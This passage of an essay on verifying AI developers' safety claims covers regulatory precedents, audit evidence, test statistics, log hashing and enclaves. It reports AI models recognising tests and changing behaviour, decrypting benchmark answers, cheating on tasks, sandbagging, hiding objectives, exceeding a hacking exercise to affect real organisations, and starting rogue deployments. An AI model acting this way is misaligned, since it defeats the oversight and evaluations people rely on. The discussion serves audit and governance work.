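Neither case shows a regulator acting on missing evidence alone. The FTC had a test result suggesting that Workado's claim was false, and it alleged that IntelliVision had made false claims as well as unsupported ones. In a third case, which was entirely about falsehood, the FTC (2026) required Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they had pretended to offer an AI service that targeted advertisements using people's private conversations.

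The consequences of an unsupported claim can also be mild. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* notes that the FTC cannot obtain monetary penalties for a first violation of the provision it used against Workado. Workado had to change its advertising, notify customers and file compliance reports. "Offence" is therefore a rather strong word for its conduct.

Enforcement also depends on political priorities. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agency said it would still pursue firms that deceive consumers about what their AI can do (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*).

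Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), so it is unclear whether the agency is relying on the reasonable-basis rule. But marketing materials and safeguard records are what it would need to compare the companies' claims with their evidence. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

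### The EU rule on environmental claims

EU law is stricter about generic environmental claims. *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) bans a trader from making such a claim to consumers if the trader is "not able to demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the ...". It applies from 27 September 2026, although some member states were still writing it into national law that June.

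Words such as "green" and "eco-friendly" are generic unless the trader explains them clearly and prominently in the same place, for example on the same packaging. "Recognised excellent environmental performance" means that the product complies with the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised ecolabelling scheme in a member state, or achieves top performance under other EU law, such as class A for energy efficiency. The recognition must also match the claim, so the Ecolabel does not support calling a product "biodegradable" if its criteria for that product don't cover biodegradability. A trader therefore breaks the rule by calling a product "green" without the right recognition, even if the product is good for the environment.

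The ban does not cover specific claims. A trader may state that all the energy used to make its packaging comes from renewable sources, subject to the general law on misleading practices. The directive pushes traders from vague claims towards testable ones, much as Zhao's restatement does for claims about AI agents.

Authorities instead judge claims about future environmental performance case by case, and can find one misleading if the trader makes it "without clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments". The trader must set out these commitments in a realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must regularly verify the plan, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

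This second approach would suit AI developers' promises about future safety measures. Nobody can check in advance whether a developer will keep such a promise, but an assessor can check whether it has a plan, a budget and a deadline. The ban on generic claims would be harder to apply to AI. EU law can tie "energy efficient" to an existing energy class, but "safe" would need an equivalent standard that people accept as sufficient.

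Both rules apply only to marketing aimed at consumers. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that the directive does not cover claims made to other businesses, and usually does not cover corporate sustainability reports, which are often mandatory and written for investors. If a company repeats material from such a report in its advertising, the rules apply to that material. An AI law with the same boundary would not cover most safety cases and technical reports, or claims made in sales to hospitals and banks.

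### Objections to the rule

Some true claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective, may be impossible to prove. If such a claim merely gets no weight, the developer can instead make the narrower claim that it ran certain searches on a certain version and found nothing, and that the same searches find a known share of deliberately hidden objectives. The impossibility of proof is a stronger objection to refusing permission for a system, because the public may then lose one that is safe and useful. That loss may be acceptable for a model that could help cause mass deaths, but not for a spelling checker. Legal penalties for a claim should depend on whether the firm had good grounds for it, since even a careful firm may be unable to remove all doubt.

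Developers also object that providing proof can expose secrets. This concern is often valid, although confidential checking reduces the risk. The FTC, for example, uses non-public requests to get evidence from individual companies, and rarely discloses such an investigation before it is complete. A developer may still fear leaks from a private assessor. But if the proof must stay secret from everyone, the claim is as poorly supported as any other claim made without evidence, even when there is a good reason for the secrecy.

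Firms might also say less. A developer that publishes nothing makes no unsupported claims, so a law that punishes only bad claims gives developers a reason to stay silent. Little is lost if they stop making claims that barely change an estimate, say from 50% to 51%, but it would be a real loss if they stopped publishing tentative results, such as an early sign that a safeguard is weaker than they had thought.

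Part of the answer is to let firms match their words to their evidence. Under the FTC's general approach, an advertiser needs the level of support that its advertisement conveys, so a firm that reports "limited tests" needs only limited tests. The stricter standard for safety claims may leave less room for this. A more effective answer is to require disclosure, which a company could not avoid by staying silent. AI Now's framework would make companies show that they comply with the law, and would put a public version of their documents in a federal database after approval.

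A harder objection to answer is that attention may shift to what is easy to prove. A developer can easily show that it ran 10,000 test prompts, but it is much harder to show that the model would behave well in circumstances nobody tested. If only proven claims count, a decision-maker may end up with impressive evidence about the wrong things. Saparning's scheme offers some protection because, in safety-critical uses, a system must reach the threshold on all five scores, so a good score on auditability cannot make up for a poor one on human control. Saparning also expects that requiring specific kinds of evidence will prevent "paper compliance". That seems too optimistic, since a company can supply every required document and still have a dangerous system. Before seeing any evidence, decision-makers would do better to list what would have to be true for the system to be acceptable, and then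 to keep the unproven items on that list.

Finally, the cost is proportionally higher for small firms. A $500,000 assessment would take 5% of the annual revenue of a firm with $10 million in sales, but a trivial share of a very large firm's. Several organisations raised this problem with the NTIA. Engine, which represents startups, warned that mandatory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. OpenAI, by contrast, told the agency that it supported licensing for the most capable future models. That is what one would expect if licensing favoured large firms, though it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors.

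These comments were about licensing, which demands more of firms than a rule that they must have evidence for what they choose to say. Under that rule, a small firm can reduce its costs by claiming less. The FTC also considers the cost of evidence when deciding how much to require, and the NTIA thought it impractical to demand certification for every AI system. AI Now shares part of the concern, arguing that complex regimes built mainly around auditing overburden small businesses. None of this justifies an exemption based on size alone, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. It would make more sense to require more evidence for systems that could do more harm.

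### When to be strict and when to weigh the evidence

The alternative to a strict rule is to weight each claim in proportion to its evidence. This is clearly a better guide to what to believe. A developer that shows an assessor its test results but not the raw logs has provided some support for its claim, and a strict rule would ignore that support.

Weighing the evidence can still lead to a decision not to release a model. Suppose that release would bring 1 unit of benefit, and that an assessor is 90% confident in the model's safeguard. If a failed safeguard would do 5 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.5 units and release is worthwhile. If a failure would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units, and release is worthwhile only if the safeguard has more than a 99.9% chance of working. A single check with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise an assessor's confidence from 50%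 to only 90%.

The argument for a strict rule is that somebody has to estimate these numbers, often while the developer is pressing for a quick decision. In the earlier example, 90% of firms without a working safeguard claimed to have one. If an official were persuaded that only 40% would do so, their estimate of the chance that a claimed safeguard works would rise from 51% to 70%, and there would be no data to settle the argument. A rule set in advance that denies permission without evidence leaves less room for this kind of persuasion. AI Now argues for simple, easily administered rules partly because it thinks that regimes relying on voluntary compliance strengthen the companies they are meant to control.

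Even under a strict rule, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The FTC's approach is a sensible compromise because it requires the firm to have evidence but adjusts the amount to the stakes. Saparning's scheme also sets different requirements for different uses. In safety-critical settings, the low end of the margin of error around each score must clear the threshold, while low-risk administrative systems may qualify on a weighted combination of scores.

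| Decision | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to permit a model that could contribute to mass casualties | Strict: no permission without adequate evidence | A mistake may be irreversible, and the developer benefits from optimistic guesses |
| Whether a firm may advertise a system as "independently tested" | Strict about having evidence, flexible about the amount | The firm can check its own files before it speaks |
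| Which of several low-risk tools to buy | Weigh the evidence | The buyer can switch if the tool disappoints |
| How much to charge for insurance | Weigh the evidence | A premium can reflect any degree of confidence |
| What an assessor should examine next | Weigh the evidence, including bare claims | A bare claim can still point to something worth checking |

Buying a diagnostic model for a hospital falls somewhere between these cases. The hospital can stop using the model, but some patients may already have been harmed by then. It could be strict about the few claims that patients' safety depends on, such as accuracy on patients like its own, and weigh the evidence for the rest.

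A decision-maker with partial evidence can also attach conditions to an approval. Saparning's scheme allows a licensing body to approve a system if the operator keeps more detailed logs, gives a person a veto over the system's actions or submits to an earlier reassessment. Such conditions are most useful when they produce the missing evidence, but they are a poor substitute for it when the first failure could be catastrophic.

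## Choosing evidence that fits the claim

A hospital that requires evidence of a diagnostic model's accuracy has to decide what to ask for. The developer could offer a signed letter, its testing policy, the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, a table of scores, or a week of access to the model. Auditing standards rank evidence partly by how reliable its source is, but an assessor also has to ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. Even perfectly reliable minutes, for example, cannot show whether the model misreads scans.

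### Statements, policies, minutes and interviews

A written representation is a signed statement by the assessed company. It establishes that a named person made the statement on a certain date, which is useful if the law punishes false statements. It may also be the only evidence on some points, such as whether managers know of test results they haven't handed over. It doesn't establish that the statement is true, and careful wording can make it misleading. "We are not aware of any training on the test questions" can be true when nobody has looked, so the assessor should ask what the signatory did to find out.

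Independent evaluators of AI models rely on what companies tell them more than the term "independent evaluation" suggests. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests over ten business days. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR used an "assurance checklist". Sato, who works at METR, said that METR had redacted details of the checklist's wording, but that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. Without the full wording, readers can't tell how much OpenAI committed itself to.

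Sometimes an assessor has only the company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in the reasoning, but they can't detect a false statement of fact that fits the argument.

A policy shows what a company told its staff to do, but not whether anyone followed it. It also gives the assessor a criterion for judging other evidence. Policies change, so the version matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An assessor who compares spring test results with a summer threshold may reach the wrong verdict.

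The wording of the threshold matters too. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The same evidence can support a claim that the risk is low while undermining a claim that no model has crossed the threshold.

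Decision records, such as minutes and approval emails, show who approved a release, when, and which documents they had. The dates are often the most useful part. If a committee approved a model on 10 June and the tests finished on 14 June, the committee did not review the final results before approving it. Minutes can't show that anyone read the attachments. People also write them knowing that outsiders may see them later, so they may leave out an objection raised in the meeting. Assessors can check the minutes against messages and drafts from the same week.

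Interviews can explain what the documents leave out, such as why a team dropped a test, and can lead the assessor to records nobody had mentioned. They are poor evidence for quantities. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey about how people used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Interviews are also less reliable if the company chooses who speaks. An assessor will learn more by asking several people the same factual question separately, and asking each for a document that would confirm the answer.

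### Logs and compute accounts

Logs can settle claims about conduct that policies cannot. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, a count that could only have come from records of the runs.

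The count applies to the conditions of the exercise. The institute had given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so nobody should expect the same rate among ordinary customers. Logs are also better evidence of what a system did than of why it did it. All of this assumes the log is genuine and complete, which has to be checked separately.

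More access to a company's internal data doesn't always make the answer clearer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a large amount of confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain.

Compute accounts record which jobs ran on a developer's chips and for how long. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the confidential information that auditors should receive. These accounts are especially useful because an assessor can independently calculate the total they should add up to. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the recorded jobs add up to 6.5 million chip-hours and idle time to 0.3 million, 0.4 million are unexplained,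 enough to run 1,000 chips for almost 17 days. The gap may have an ordinary explanation, and the assessor can ask the developer for it.

Accounts like these can support claims such as "we spent a tenth of our computing power on safety research" or "we trained no other large model this year". They can't show what a model learned, or whether the safety research was any good. They mislead when the developer decides which projects count as "safety", or when it rents chips elsewhere and leaves them out of the inventory. Electricity records and invoices from cloud providers can help reveal the missing chips, but someone has to inspect a sample of the jobs to check whether they were labelled correctly.

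### Repeating the developer's tests and running new ones

An assessor can repeat a developer's test on the same model version with the same settings. If the scores match, the developer probably reported its result honestly and ran the test roughly as described. That may be all the evidence the assessor needs for the claim "our model scored 84% on this benchmark".

However, repeating a test also repeats any flaws in the original. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. An assessor who re-ran the benchmark and looked only at the score could easily have confirmed a result that included such cases. Anthropic later improved its method of detecting these shortcuts, found three more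 in its best single-agent run, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, it flagged 11 answers and re-ran those questions with the leaks blocked. Eight of the answers were still correct. The changes to the scores were tiny, but finding the shortcuts required someone to read what the model did.

A more serious worry is that a developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on the test without acquiring the quality the test is meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about the alignment benchmarks companies report, where it is hard to tell good behaviour from behaviour learned for the test.

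New tests reduce this problem, because the developer can't have trained for questions it has never seen. They also let the assessor test what the developer neglected. Their usual weakness is that the assessor has too little time. An outsider with ten days may not learn how to get the best out of a model that the developer's staff have used for months, and so may underestimate it. A broken tool or similar fault in an unfamiliar test can also look like inability in the results, so an assessor should read the failed attempts before concluding that a model can't do something.

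### What a clean test record can establish

A single success, if the assessor has checked it properly, shows that a model can do a task. Failures are much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the assessor may have prompted it badly, given it too little time or chosen the wrong tasks. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before had solved, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

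Claims that a bad event is rare are easier to quantify. Suppose an assessor sends a model 3,000 requests for dangerous help and it refuses every one. If it fails at a constant rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants the highest failure rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

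If a system passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper bound on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

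The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, a model would pass all 3,000 tests at most about 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.1%. A clean record is also not hard to get, because a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time.

Real use breaks the assumptions behind this calculation, usually in the direction that makes the model look too safe.

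The tests are rarely independent. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of tests partly because the set consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If an assessor's 3,000 prompts are variants of 30 scenarios, and the model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, the assessor in effect has only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. With three scenarios, the exact formula gives a bound of 63%, which rules out very little.

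Real users also ask for things the testers didn't think of, and some of them are trying to make the model fail. An attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it, so the average failure rate over a tester's prompts may be a poor measure of the harm. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.2%. And the developer may update the model or give it new tools the week after the tests.

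Sampling from actual use avoids some of these problems. An assessor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations doesn't have to guess what customers ask, and there is no test for the model to recognise. But the product has to be in use already, customers' privacy limits what the assessor can read, and the sample will contain few of the most dangerous requests. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a biological weapon, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Assessing rare and severe misuse therefore requires testers who try to cause it.

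A few real failures can change an assessment more than many tests that find no problems. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low", but raised it to "low" after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model with evaluation awareness can tell the two apart. It may behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, or worse, because it treats the consequences as not real.

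Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about them, such as whether the requester seemed to have a genuine need for the answer. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the commercial models the newest in each family did best.

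The result depends on which questions are asked. Using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. About 11% of the variation in ratings came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, which should have made no difference. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but it used different transcripts and questions, so the two sets of scores can't be compared to show a trend.

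Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. They treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Their measurements don't show whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

Evidence on that point arrived in November 2026. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for barely estimating how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because the 43% could include both cases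 where the model turns down a bribe because it suspects a test and cases where it only answers more formally, and the first kind is much more worrying.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But an assessor who had run only the labelled version could have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the label.

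Developers can also try to directly suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this inside Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. That might mean the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic pointed out that suspicion may be part of how the model spots people who want to misuse it, in which case it would be just as suspicious in real use.

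The easiest response for an assessor is to run the important tests twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and report the difference. Matching results are only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised both as tests.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) turns these difficulties into an argument about law. It calls assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A claim that rests on fragile assurance may well be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

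Seth and Sankarapu's central point concerns claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during tests can leave the same record as a model that never had one. If the hiding is perfect, a clean record is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives the assessor no evidence either way. Real models don't hide objectives perfectly, so tests provide some evidence, but how much depends on how well the model hides, which the assessor doesn't know. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified inputs.

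They then argue that laws and official guidance are written as if assessors could check more than they can. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access that an instrument's accepted evidence depends on and the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They coded 21 instruments, from the EU's AI Act to voluntary company frameworks. Green meant that evaluators could routinely check the claims, amber that special access arrangements might make this possible, and red that checking would require access that evaluators do not have at scale.

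| Coding | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Part green, part amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire |
| Amber | 16 | The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Red | 3 | California's SB-53; California's vetoed SB-1047; the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment |
| No colour | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

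Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is a matter of judgement. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They mention four red rows in the text, but their table has three, apparently because they counted SB-1047 twice.

The coding of SB-53 is more troubling. The law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a description is meaningful only if the developer can establish things like the absence of hidden objectives, and they code the law red because nobody can verify that. But SB-53 accepts tests and documents as evidence. South Korea's act has the same access code and is coded amber. The colour therefore seems to depend more on how ambitious a claim the coder reads into the law than on the access its evidence requires.

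They tested whether their main finding would hold if other people coded the disputed rows differently, and it did. But the finding is only that no instrument is green for every claim it covers, and one uncheckable claim is enough to keep an instrument from being green. The argument about absence would be just as strong without the 21 rows, which are more useful as a list of places where a regulator should say which claims it expects tests to settle.

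Cotra draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty, arguing that outsiders should spend less effort on verification and more on producing and publishing new evidence. Cotra's reasons are that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the science is too young for anyone to know what good evidence would look like. This argument makes sense for claims about hidden objectives, but it is less persuasive for the claim that a developer ran its tests before release, because an assessor can check that now.

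### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's outputs can't show whether it is hiding something, the obvious step is to examine its internals. Seth and Sankarapu think this is necessary but not yet sufficient, and cite two studies as the best evidence that it can work.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing game. The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it predicted these graders would score highly, including things the training had never rewarded. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three found the hidden objective, using interpretability tools, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data.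 The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no access to the training data, did not find it.

The game shows that skilled people with deep access can find a planted objective. It doesn't show that the interpretability tools made the difference, because the losing team lacked both the model's internals and its training data. The game involved only four teams and one model, and no team had to investigate a model without a planted objective, so we don't know how often they would have raised a false alarm. In the AuditBench tests, the investigating agent did best with black-box tools. That result counts somewhat against Seth and Sankarapu's view that an assessor needs internal evidence for this kind of claim, although both the game and AuditBench provide little evidence about objectives that arise by accident.

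The other study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), used linear probes to detect deception. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a network to estimate whether a concept is present. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases in which the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct deceived someone, for example by concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers.

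These numbers are impressive, but a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million answers are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 950 of them but also flag about 9,990 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. That is good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for accusing a developer of wrongdoing. The researchers judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence. The probe also learned from examples that people had labelled as deceptive, so it may miss a model that deceives in other ways.

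Tools that examine a model's internals have also clearly failed in some cases. Sparse autoencoders, which were among the techniques used in the auditing game, try to break a network's activity into separate, meaningful features. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, and one from February 2026 that questions whether they beat random baselines. Another study found that automatically labelled features were of little use for detecting strategic lies.

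Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects the relevant concept, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on cases the assessor holds back
- an experiment showing that disabling particular parts of the network changes the behaviour
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

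The assessor would reproduce all three inside secure hardware, with a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if it is bad for the developer. They think the first parts are feasible now for models up to about 70 billion parameters, but that the full programme is not feasible for the largest models. Requiring several methods to agree is sensible, because a developer could train a model to satisfy any one of them.

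But the pilot would not settle the claim that motivated it, "the model has no hidden objective", because it covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. Seth and Sankarapu say that claims without a testable condition are out of scope. They also say that governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims if internal evidence can't be made reproducible, though it would be reasonable for governments to ask for this already.

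### The least evidence that could settle a claim

Broad claims usually need several kinds of evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside four developers could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It could test the models' abilities itself, but whether an attempt would succeed depended on each company's monitoring, and METR needed information from the companies to assess that. It needed both kinds of evidence to conclude that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

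For narrower claims, the table gives the minimum evidence an assessor should ask for, assuming the records are genuine. No evidence is currently sufficient for two of the claims, so the table gives the strongest narrower claim instead.

| Claim | Least evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| "We have a policy on this" | The dated version of the policy in force at the time |
| "We tested this version before release" | Run logs that identify the model version, and a release date from a separate system |
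| "A committee reviewed the results before approving release" | The approval record, the dated results, and proof that the committee had them; interviews to find out how seriously it read them |
| "The model scored 84% on this test" | A repeat on the same version and settings, with someone reading a sample of the answers |
| "Every action of this kind followed the policy" | A complete log from a system the agent does not control, matched against approvals |
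| "We spent a tenth of our computing power on safety" | Total chip-hours reconciled with job records, and a sample of jobs opened to check their labels |
| "The model can do this task" | One success that the assessor has checked |
| "The model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary uses" | About 3,000 randomly sampled real uses with no failures, and a grader that misses very few |
| "The model cannot do this task" | Nothing settles it. The narrower claim is that capable testers, with enough time and deep access, failed to get it to do the task or easier versions of it |
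| "The model has no hidden objective" | Nothing settles it. The narrower claim is that specified searches found none, and that they find a known share of planted ones |

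## Checking that records are authentic and complete

A run log can show whether a developer tested a model before releasing it, if nobody has doctored the log. An assessor should therefore ask who could have altered a record without anyone noticing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sorts evidence into four grades on this basis.

| Grade | Type of record | Tampering that could still escape detection |
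|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | Changes by anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | Logs that the model's provider controls | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | False entries that the provider invents before the witness receives the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | A compromise of the hardware's own protections |

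The evidence as a whole gets the same grade as the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If that record is an editable release log, the developer cannot raise the grade by supplying a hundred well-protected test files.

Grade 2 will often be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model of audits of a purchasing agent with four kinds of fault, and using grade 3 evidence detected no more of them than using grade 2. Grade 3 helps only if the provider might invent records from the start. Many logs will not reach even grade 2, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not require tampering with those logs to be detectable. Higher grades also mean keeping more records for longer, some containing personal data, so it makes sense to protect only the records that matter to the conclusion.

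### Hashes, chains and outside witnesses

A hash, the fingerprint that identified attachments in the email case, also lets a developer commit to a file without revealing it. Suppose a developer sends an assessor the hash of its test plan in March, runs the tests in April and hands over the plan in May. The assessor then hashes the plan, and if the developer has rewritten it to suit the test results, the new hash won't match the one from March. When the content is easy to guess, such as a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the assessor could hash every possible score and learn the real one before the developer reveals it. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

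A hash chain protects a whole log because each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose a developer runs a safety test three times and logs 4, 9 and 2 failures. A toy rule could start with a fingerprint of 0, then for each entry multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
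| 4 | 0 × 7 + 4 = 4 | 04 |
| 9 | 4 × 7 + 9 = 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 37 × 7 + 2 = 261 | 61 |

If the developer later changes the 9 to a 1, the second fingerprint should be 29, and an assessor who repeats the sums will notice that the log still has 37. But a developer who controls the log can also recalculate the fingerprints from that entry onward, so that the log has 04, 29 and 05. The new chain is consistent, so nobody who sees only that chain can tell it was rewritten.

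After the third run, the developer can send the fingerprint, 61, to a witness it does not control, such as a timestamping service or the assessor. The rewritten chain ends in 05, which doesn't match the fingerprint the witness holds. The witness doesn't need to see the entries. The developer can still rewrite, undetected, anything it has logged since it last sent a fingerprint, so sending one every hour is much better than sending one every month.

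The toy rule is too weak for real use because the developer could also change the last entry from 2 to 58, which would bring the final fingerprint back to 61. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 make such a match practically impossible to find. Many logs also arrange their hashes in a tree, so an assessor can confirm that an entry is in the log without reading the others.

None of this ensures that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a coding harness. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to aider and made it falsify its own log, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider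 can check without trusting the framework itself.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The computer's chip can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of which program is running inside the enclave. The signing key never leaves the chip, so the owner can't forge the statement with ordinary software.

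Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to let a developer and an assessor run a test together without showing each other their secrets. In outline, it works like this:

1. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing that key and a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the assessor check the signature against the chip vendor's public key, and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.
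3. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only the enclave can read them. The assessor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions.

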